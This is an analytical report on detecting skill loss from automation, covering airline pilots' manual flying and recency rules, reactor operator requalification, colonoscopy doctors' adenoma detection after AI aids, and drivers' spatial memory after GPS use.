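Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments. None of the nine specified how long pilots had to fly manually in initial simulator training. Pilots could avoid manual flying even in graded checks, because the FAA allowed varying levels of automation in them. A pilot who conducted checks for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots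 "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake.

The DOT Office of Inspector General asked the FAA for standards to determine whether pilots get enough opportunity to build and keep their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to a training rule it had published in November 2013, which added hand-flown departures and arrivals, recovery from stalls and other manoeuvres. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew these would be enough. They also wanted measures of how well pilots monitor the automation. The FAA offered to define monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training.

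### Guidance since 2016

The FAA's next alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further by encouraging airlines to let pilots hand-fly entire departures and arrivals at least periodically, and practise with different parts of the automation switched off. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

That caution is reasonable, because Ebbatson's link between recent practice and steadier speed does not establish how many hand-flown approaches are enough. But finding out would require recording how much pilots fly by hand and then testing them without automation, which the FAA's advice did not oblige airlines to do. In October 2020 the FAA announced a survey of how airlines had incorporated the 2017 alert. The survey would collect anonymous information on policies and procedures, which could show whether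 airlines permit practice but not how well pilots fly.

The current US guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without the force of law. It repeats the advice on quotas and calls for regular evaluation of manual flying. The FAA also warns that many of the required hand-flown exercises, such as an approach on one engine, may not measure pilots' underlying skill because pilots know them well. It suggests adding less familiar tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrottle or guidance from controllers.

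European guidance is also voluntary, and more cautious about practising with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA noted that the FAA's circular allows for extensive manual flight in normal operations, and called for a careful assessment of the conditions first. It found that European airlines' policies ranged from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA did not consider the safety concern serious enough for a binding directive.

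A survey of airline training managers gives a more favorable picture of Europe. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that all the European respondents trained manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. But the survey covered only 22 or 23 airlines worldwide (the article gives both numbers), so it could easily have missed the restrictive airlines that EASA describes.

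### Accidents as a warning

Without regular measurements, an accident may be the first sign of lost skill. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover. All 228 people on board died. The 2012 final report by France's Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The crash may therefore reflect skills never learned (never-skilling) at least as much as skills lost (atrophy). The FAA's 2013 training rule added hand-flying without reliable airspeed, but US airlines had until 2019 to comply.

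Asiana 214 crashed short of a runway at San Francisco in July 2013, six months after the FAA's first alert. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that the crew did not properly understand the automation, let the speed drop because they monitored it poorly, and failed to break off the approach correctly. The finding does not establish whether the same pilots could have flown a good approach by hand if they had understood the automation.

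Accidents are also too rare to reveal a trend. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites an NTSB study of 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, or fewer than three a year. At that rate, a year with six or more would occur about once in fourteen years even if the underlying risk stayed the same. Any one skill contributes to only some accidents, so a regulator could wait a very long time for a significant rise.

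### Three landings in 90 days

The binding rule on recent practice is much older than the guidance. Under *Pilot qualification*, section 121.439 in Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot may serve on an airline flight only if they have made three takeoffs and three landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A recency rule like this one requires a person to have performed a task a set number of times within a recent period. As of July 2026, pilots could make all of these takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator. Europe's licensing rule, FCL.060, similarly requires three takeoffs, approaches and landings in 90 days.

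The US rule does not mention the autopilot, so a pilot can let it fly nearly the whole approach, take over shortly before the runway, and count the landing. Pilots can normally engage the autopilot at 500 feet, seconds after takeoff. If a pilot flies the last two minutes of each approach by hand, the three required landings add up to six minutes of manual approach flying in three months. Navigating without the flight computer, a weak point for Casner's pilots, does not count towards the requirement.

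US commuter and charter operators come under a different rule, *Pilot qualifications*, with slightly stricter wording. It requires captains carrying passengers to have made their three takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls", but it does not specify how they must fly the approach.

Airline pilots who miss the 90-day deadline must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest height to which their airline may descend without seeing the runway. The check pilot must certify that they are proficient and can demand further manoeuvres. Airline pilots routinely do this in a simulator, according to FLYING's *Comparing Currency*. For pilots who meet the deadline, the recency rule sets no standard for how well they fly, although they still take the airline's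 periodic checks.

The minimum of three landings in 90 days is also too low to identify pilots like the less accurate of Haslbeck's long-haul captains. At their recent rate, the captains would have averaged about ten landings in that period, yet about a quarter of them exceeded the limit on a hand-flown approach. Lack of practice may not be the only reason, but the result does not support the idea that three landings are enough.

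### Shifts and tests for reactor operators

US reactor operators need far more recent experience to stay on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator to work at a particular plant. *Licenses*, part of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires power-reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers, before resuming their duties.

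These hours probably do more to prevent the out-of-the-loop problem than to prevent skill atrophy. They keep operators familiar with the current state of the plant and one another's routines. But an operator can complete 60 uneventful hours without performing any of the actions an emergency would require.

The NRC therefore requires tests as well. Operators must complete a requalification programme lasting no more than two years, pass a comprehensive written exam and take an annual operating test. The code lists 27 control tasks and plant failures to practise, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. The annual ones include starting up and shutting down the reactor, making large power changes with the control rods in manual, and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. The two-year ones include a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction.

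Operators can perform many of these tasks on a simulator, which lets them practise accidents they would not stage in a working plant. Senior operators get credit for directing a task while someone else handles the controls, and the NRC can approve a plant's own training programme in place of the standard one. The NRC interprets "annual" testing as at least one test per calendar year, so an operator tested in January of one year and December of the next would go almost two years between tests.

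This system is most useful for measuring fallback capacity because of how the NRC interprets the results. In *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2011), its staff treated exam results as a guide to how operators perform in the plant and compared the exams to the routine tests that plants run on their equipment. Under this approach, a rise in failures is evidence about the condition of the plant as well as about the individuals who failed.

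### The record of failures

The NRC once examined every licensed operator itself. A 1987 rule required operators to pass an NRC exam to renew their six-year licences. The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) reports that by fiscal year 1991 the pass rate had risen from 83 to 91 percent for individuals and from 81 to 90 percent for plants' training programmes. Ten of the first 79 programme evaluations were unsatisfactory, compared with six of the next 120.

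The fall in the individual failure rate from 17 to 9 percent suggests that operators improved, but it has other possible explanations. The NRC revised its exam procedures in 1988, partway through the period, and the plants had time to learn what its examiners were looking for. According to an industry representative, plants also commonly rearranged their crews for the exam by grouping people whose six years were about to end, so the crew that took the test was not necessarily a crew that worked together.

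In March 1994 the NRC stopped giving these universal exams and began inspecting the plants' own exams instead. It argued that its examiners were largely duplicating the plants' work. In pilot exams in 1991, NRC and plant evaluators had graded the same crews independently and agreed. Of 42 public comments on the proposal, 36 supported the change. Vermont objected that an NRC exam had uncovered an unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant. Illinois doubted that plants would keep up their standards without periodic independent tests.

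The NRC answered that inspections would have caught the problems at Vermont Yankee too. Its pilot exams are good evidence that plant evaluators can grade accurately alongside federal examiners, but weaker evidence of what happens when those examiners are absent. NRC (1999) lists weaknesses that inspectors had noted under the new arrangement, including repeated test items, poorly validated tasks and an inability to test every operator annually. Each makes a pass rate harder to interpret, and repeating test items can even raise the rate while skill falls.

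The NRC still receives the results, which a regional examiner collects from the plant after each exam cycle. Under Part 53 of the federal code, a newer framework for licensing reactors, plants must promptly send a summary for each operator. But the results on the agency's public page, *Examination Schedule and Results*, come from initial licensing exams. Recent pass rates on the initial operating test are about 96 to 100 percent, but these are for people who have just finished training, so they do not measure whether skill declines later. A public series of requalification results would be much more informative, and the NRC appears to have most of the data needed to produce one.

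Such a series would have to pool many plants. A plant with 40 operators, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, would average two failures a year but would have four or more about one year in seven by chance alone. When the NRC grades the seriousness of problems with a plant's programme, one step is to check whether more than 40 percent of individuals or crews failed. That threshold can identify a programme in serious trouble, but it would not detect a slow rise in the failure rate from 5 to 15 percent.

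Publishing scores would be better still, because pass rates don't show changes among people who pass. If scores follow a bell curve and the average operator is two standard deviations above the pass mark, about 98 percent pass. If everyone's skill then fell by half a standard deviation, about 93 percent would still pass.

### Comparing the indicators

Regulators and airlines can look for lost skill in records of practice, tests, flight data and people's own accounts, each of which misses something different.

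| Indicator | What it detects | How early | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or landings | Lack of exposure to the task | Possibly before skill declines | Choose easy conditions, or count time spent monitoring |
| Test results | Inability to do the tested task | At the next test after the decline | Rehearse known exercises, use automation early, or rearrange crews |
| Flight-data recordings | How often and how precisely pilots fly by hand | Within weeks, if the airline analyses them | Leave the autopilot on, or hand-fly only in good weather |
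| Self-report | Low confidence, and reasons for not practising | Possibly before the other indicators | Exaggerate practice or ability |

Self-report is the least reliable of these for measuring skill. Eighty percent of Gillen's overconfident pilots had reported that they typically hand-flew below 10,000 feet. Airlines may not know much more, since 30 percent of respondents in a survey reported by Halldale admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. All the European airlines claimed to have that knowledge, but Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey, questioned some of their answers. Asking people is more useful for finding out why they do not practise, because flight recorders do not capture their reasons.

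Airlines gave flight data monitoring as one reason that some pilots avoid flying by hand. The software flags departures from normal limits, and these pilots do not want to appear in its reports. This can make the data misleading, because an airline whose rusty pilots leave the autopilot on may record fewer deviations than one whose pilots practise. An airline therefore has to consider how much its pilots fly by hand together with how precisely they do it.

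The recordings can still reveal problems that ordinary safety reports miss. Advani described one airline outside Europe where 25 to 30 percent of pilots used a significant amount of rudder, the control that swings the nose left or right, after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The airline had not necessarily flagged their landings as bad. The evidence is a conference talk about a single airline, with no earlier measurement to show whether the habit was new.

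EASA recommends that airlines use flight data to watch for deviations from their average precision as they adjust their policies on manual flying. An average works well for spotting an unusual pilot or a sudden change, but less well for detecting a slow decline across the whole airline. If the airline keeps updating the average, the standard drops as its pilots become less precise. A fixed standard, such as a one-dot deviation from the approach beams, avoids this.

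Flight data also cannot show how a pilot would handle a failure that has not happened, so airlines still need tests for rare events. Unfamiliar exercises like the FAA's 20-mile approach are harder to rehearse, but they lose that advantage once pilots expect them. Examiners therefore have to keep changing the exercises while keeping them equally difficult, because otherwise a change in scores may only reflect a harder or easier test.

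## Colonoscopy doctors before and after AI detection

Colonoscopy doctors look for polyps every working day, and laboratories examine the tissue the doctors remove. A hospital can therefore measure their unaided skill during ordinary work, without a simulator or a rehearsed exercise.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while inspecting the lining to find and remove adenomas before they become cancer. Doctors miss 20 to 26 percent of adenomas in routine practice, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Some never appear on the screen, perhaps because a fold of the bowel hides them. Others appear, but the doctor does not recognise them.

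An AI detection aid can help only with adenomas that are on the screen. A neural network trained on labelled images checks the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining). The doctor still steers the camera, judges whether the marked spot is a polyp and removes it. Doctors therefore keep practising much of the job, and the part most at risk is the habit of searching carefully.

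### What the detection rate measures

The standard measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes Dutch screening data with up to ten years of follow-up. In these data, good-quality colonoscopy protected patients even against cancers diagnosed more than four years afterwards, which doctors had often assumed were new growths rather than missed ones.

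Doctors usually detect more with the AI aid on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 percent with the aid and 36.7 percent without. The benefit is less reliable in everyday practice. A three-month trial at Zhou's hospital at Stanford found no significant difference (40.1 percent with the aid, 41.8 percent without).

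It is also uncertain how much the extra adenomas matter. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial at hospitals where detection was already high. The additional finds were mostly very small, and doctors found about as many advanced adenomas without the aid as with it. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the aid reduces bowel cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11 percent of patients developed cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 percent in the period before AI, but other aspects of care may also have changed between the two periods.

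Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the detection rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If software detects extra tiny adenomas without making doctors more thorough, the rate can rise even though no more cancers are prevented. This is a good reason to distrust rates achieved with the software, but it is less of a problem for an unaided test, where the rate again depends on the doctor's own inspection.

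A more serious problem for measuring skill is that the detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, so a drop in the rate alone does not show that the doctor has become less skilled. Suppose that 40 percent of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds at least one in 71 percent of those patients. The detection rate is then 28.4 percent. It would drop to 22.4 percent if the doctor found adenomas in only 56 percent of the patients who had them, or if the doctor searched as well as before but only 31.5 percent of patients had an adenoma.

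### Fewer adenomas found without AI

Those two rates come from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study that started most of the debate. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced a detection aid as part of a trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, at random. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the aid was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the system.

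The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the aid arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21 percent in relative terms.

Budzyń and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio adjusted for some differences between the patients. The odds of finding an adenoma are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one. After the aid arrived, the adjusted odds were 0.69 times their earlier value (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.89). From a starting rate of 28.4 percent, that is a fall to about 21.5 percent, slightly larger than the unadjusted fall.

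The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique finds this somewhat reassuring because cancers and large polyps are easier to see. But with 14 cancers in total, the study could have detected only a dramatic change in cancer detection.

The centres differed a great deal. The rates after the introduction follow from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues give for each centre.

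| Centre | Before the aid | After the aid, without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, and Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk of losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean can also explain this pattern. With only about 200 patients per centre, a very high rate is often partly luck and tends to be lower when measured again. Regression to the mean can't explain why the rate fell across all four centres together, since nobody chose them for having unusually good results that autumn. However, the overall result depends fairly heavily on Centre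 3. Without it, the rate falls from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, and the interval for the difference runs from −9.5 to +0.6 percentage points.

The decline in the detection rate also comes largely from a few doctors. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women, who account for about two-thirds of the lost detections. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women's skill more, so the difference probably reflects luck, where they worked or which patients they saw.

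### Patients, workload and expectations

The fall of 21 percent equals a loss of skill only if the patients, the doctors' effort and their working conditions stayed the same. The trial's random assignment does not guarantee this, because it only makes AI days comparable with non-AI days after the aid arrived, while the main result compares the periods before and after its arrival.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Adenomas are more common in men and less common in younger people. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over or under 60, which is crude but probably good enough. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of the older group and 14.8 percent of the younger. For age alone to lower the overall rate by six points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to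 fall by about 29 points, and a three-year drop in the median age suggests a much smaller fall.

Differences in why patients were examined are harder to rule out as an explanation. In later Norwegian data, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients being checked after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30 percent of those with symptoms. The final Polish model separated patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, from everyone else. It could not divide them much further, because the records gave no reason for examining 35 percent of patients before the aid arrived and 40 percent after. However, the detection rate fell in every category of patient, though no single fall was statistically significant.

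In the middle of the study, on 1 January 2022, Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the increase replaced screening work that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. The change in the mix of patients seems at least as important. Budzyń and colleagues did not adjust for either change, and had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which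 would have shown whether they were hurrying.

Zhou also notes that it is unclear from the article whether the centres had randomly assigned all the patients who had colonoscopies without AI. If staff had any say in who came on which day, the non-AI group could have been different from the start.

In the second period, doctors using the AI aid found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients (186 of 734). That is higher than the 22.4 percent found without it, though a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. But it is lower than the 28.4 percent the same doctors found before they had any AI. Both later rates could be lower because fewer patients had adenomas after January. Deskilling could also have lowered both, because the doctor still steers the camera when the aid is on. The results with AI therefore don't settle the cause, but they make a change in the patients or working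 conditions more plausible than it seems from the headline figures alone.

Budzyń and colleagues go further and suggest from the same numbers that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because regular exposure to the aid had made the doctors in the comparison group worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors in each trial had used the aid before.

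Even if the doctors did search less well, they may not have lost any skill. In the diagnostic colonoscopies the researchers counted after AI was introduced, each doctor did an average of about 39 with AI and about 34 without it. Doctors with decades of experience who still do nearly half of these examinations without AI are not short of practice. Osmani asked whether they had simply changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI.

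Neither experiment tested people after a long period of using AI, and the doctors in Poland could see whether the aid was on. But a change in attention fits a three-month decline better than a loss of skill does. The cause makes no difference to a patient examined on a day without AI, but it matters to the hospital, because a doctor who has stopped concentrating may recover much faster than one who has forgotten how to recognise a flat adenoma.

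### The published debate

Several doctors responded in the journal. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the fall may reflect "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a polyp. They treat the study as showing that this is already happening, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where the doctors' attention went. The letter also gives practical advice that does not depend on this theory, which is that hospitals should record performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work with the AI off.

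In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might learn to look for the software's boxes instead of for polyps. They also mentioned sessile serrated lesions, growths that can lead to cancer but do not count towards the adenoma detection rate. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed in their reply that any loss might be greater for these lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They described their study as "designed to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

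News coverage has been less cautious. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) presents the Polish result as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities, although Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, told Lenharo that more studies were needed to confirm it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

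### Studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 doctors at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed the AI aid in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when they do not. A lasting change in performance appears as a change in the slope of this total.

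Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25 percent before they began using the AI aid kept improving in examinations without it. Those who started below 25 percent neither improved nor got worse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong because every doctor used the aid, so there is no way to know how much they would have improved over the three years without it. AI could have slowed their improvement without causing a visible decline. The editorial mentions that developers of the AI system were on the research team. It also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

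Henry and East noted that invasive cancers made up 1.8 percent in the Japanese study's non-AI group and 0.7 percent in its AI group, and suggested that the aid might distract doctors with trivial polyps. The Japanese team's response, *Reply to Henry and East*, gives the counts as 31 and 16. The percentages are probably shares of all the growths found, because the counts are too low for them to be shares of patients. The AI group's share would then look smaller partly because doctors using AI found more small polyps. Even so, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 between equal groups would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, which is hard to miss with or without AI. The more likely explanation, which the Japanese team prefers, is that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching did not capture. Such differences would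 also weaken the main finding, which relies on the same matching.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The Norwegian registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

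| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase, but their patients were also older, and after adjustment the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Three of these seven doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during the average of 17 months between the two phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

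For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish ones, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the aid than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have disliked the system or paid it little attention. If so, they never came to depend on it, and removing it would reveal little about lost skill. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it would miss any decline in finding the smallest adenomas, which make up most of the extra ones found with AI.

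Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Mori from the Polish study, suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial could not show this directly because they pooled each doctor's results over the whole final phase instead of comparing the first weeks with later ones.

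### Learning with the aid

Trainees who use AI might never learn to search for themselves, or the software might teach them what a subtle polyp looks like. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained doctors in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor then did without AI, the AI-trained doctors had a detection rate of 35.5 percent and the others 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer on the inspection, though the times were missing for 38 percent of patients.

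This result is the opposite of never-skilling, but it compares only six doctors. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's rate precise, but three doctors per group is still a small sample. Even if all three AI-trained doctors outperformed the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty. The trainees were also not randomly assigned to the two groups.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a larger experiment on a different task. They had 336 medical students diagnose lung cancer, and varied whether the students had AI during training, during the diagnosis, or both. Training with AI improved the students' accuracy independently of whether they had it for the diagnosis. Software that teaches may therefore build skill that people keep, at least for a while, after they lose access to it. The experiment does not show that software that only marks the answer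 during routine work does the same.

### Rereading the same scans

Radiologists can reread old images, so a before-and-after comparison can use the same patients. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, three senior radiologists reread 980 chest scans that they had reported before their hospital introduced AI. They had since used AI for about 26 months to look for lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. They reread the scans unaided after they stopped using AI, and again after three months without it.

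The radiologists originally reported at least one nodule in 37.8 percent of the scans. This fell to 26.5 percent just after they stopped, then rose to 43.2 percent three months later. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less. Each radiologist read the same scans each time, so a change in patients cannot explain the drop.

However, the first reading was part of real patient care and the later ones were for research, so the radiologists may have been less careful about tiny spots by then. That would help explain the first drop but not the rise afterwards, because they did the second and third readings under the same conditions. The rise could be recovery, but they may also have remembered some of the scans or tried harder. They ended above their original rate, which suggests that recovered skill was not the only cause. Nobody established which nodules were really there,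 so it is impossible to tell whether the radiologists were seeing more at the end or just reporting more doubtful spots. The experiment is a strong reason to run a larger one, but with three readers it does not yet give a good estimate of how much skill people lose or how fast it returns.

### What a decisive study would need

A good study would start with a baseline for each doctor, but the detection rate is a slow way to get one. Researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies before and another 820 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in a single doctor's rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each across both periods combined. Testing doctors on recorded videos with known adenomas would be much quicker, and every doctor could watch the same ones. Researchers could also count false alarms. But watching a video does not test how well a doctor exposes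 the lining, so researchers would still need detection rates from real patients, pooled across many doctors.

A better trial would randomly assign some doctors to keep the AI and others to give it up, and would include a group that had never used it to show how much performance changes anyway. In Poland, only the days with AI were chosen at random, and every doctor was exposed to it. The four Polish centres also introduced AI within three weeks of one another, just before the screening programme was suspended, so there was no centre without AI to show the effect of the suspension alone. Staggering the starting dates would avoid this.

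Finally, the researchers would test the doctors immediately after the aid is removed, and again after several weeks and several months. If performance returns within days, the doctors had probably relaxed their attention. If it returns only with practice, they had more likely lost skill. Recording inspection times and whether the aid was on for each colonoscopy would help. Even very large datasets can lack a record of when the aid was used. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that researchers studying US veterans' hospitals had no record of which procedures used AI, so they could not have separated the doctors' unaided performance from their performance with AI.

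## Drivers who rely on satellite navigation

Driving tests mostly examine control of the car and knowledge of the rules of the road, so few drivers have had to prove they can find their way. Researchers studying whether satellite navigation erodes that skill therefore rarely have an earlier score to compare with. Instead, they usually ask people how much they use satellite navigation and then test them without it. The best-known study of this kind, *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), also retested a few drivers three years later.

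### Mental maps and learned turns

People can find their way with a mental map or by following learned turns. A driver with a mental map knows where places are in relation to one another, for instance that the station is north of the river and east of the park, and can work out another route if a road is closed. A driver who has learned the turns knows to go left at the church and right at the bank. This takes little thought on a familiar route but fails from a different starting point. According to Dahmani and Bohbot, mental maps depend on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also stores memories of events, while learned turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits.

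Turn-by-turn directions give drivers little practice at working out where places are or remembering which turn goes with which landmark, because the device announces each turn. Dahmani and Bohbot liken following GPS to using learned turns, but the driver is responding to a voice rather than a landmark. Someone could drive a route many times this way and still not know where to turn without the voice. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* makes a related point about paper maps, which require the reader to keep checking the map against the surroundings.

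Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, surveyed 249 young adults and found that they used GPS most often to check traffic and arrival times. Even an excellent mental map would not supply that information. Hours of GPS use are therefore only a rough guide to how much navigation practice someone has missed.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 healthy adults aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week. Interviewers asked how many hours a week they used GPS, how long they had used it and whether the amount had changed, then estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use. Questionnaires also measured how often the drivers had relied on GPS in the past month and how dependent on it they felt.

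The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without GPS. In the first, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids around them. The drivers saw the paths in six pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently but left the objects where they were. To find the objects reliably, a driver now had to know where the paths lay in relation to the landmarks, because a memorised turn such as "go left when I see the pyramids" would often be wrong. The drivers did two rounds with the new pairs, each scored out of four.

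In the second maze, drivers collected objects from four of eight paths and then had to find the other four without revisiting the first ones. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had remembered the paths.

The table gives the correlations with GPS use and their 95 percent intervals. The column for the thirteen drivers who came back for the retest shows how their GPS use since the first test was related to the change in their scores, adjusted for their first score and earlier GPS use.

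| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the first maze | −0.06 (−0.32 to 0.18) | 0.12 (−0.29 to 0.65) |
| First round with new pairs | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) |
| Second round with new pairs | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.15) | −0.68 (−0.91 to −0.10) |
| Map drawing | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.52 (−0.79 to −0.21) |
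| Use of a mental map in the second maze | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) | −0.27 (−0.77 to 0.44) |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.05) | −0.32 (−0.68 to −0.05) |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 (−0.42 to −0.09) | −0.57 (−0.95 to 0.61) |

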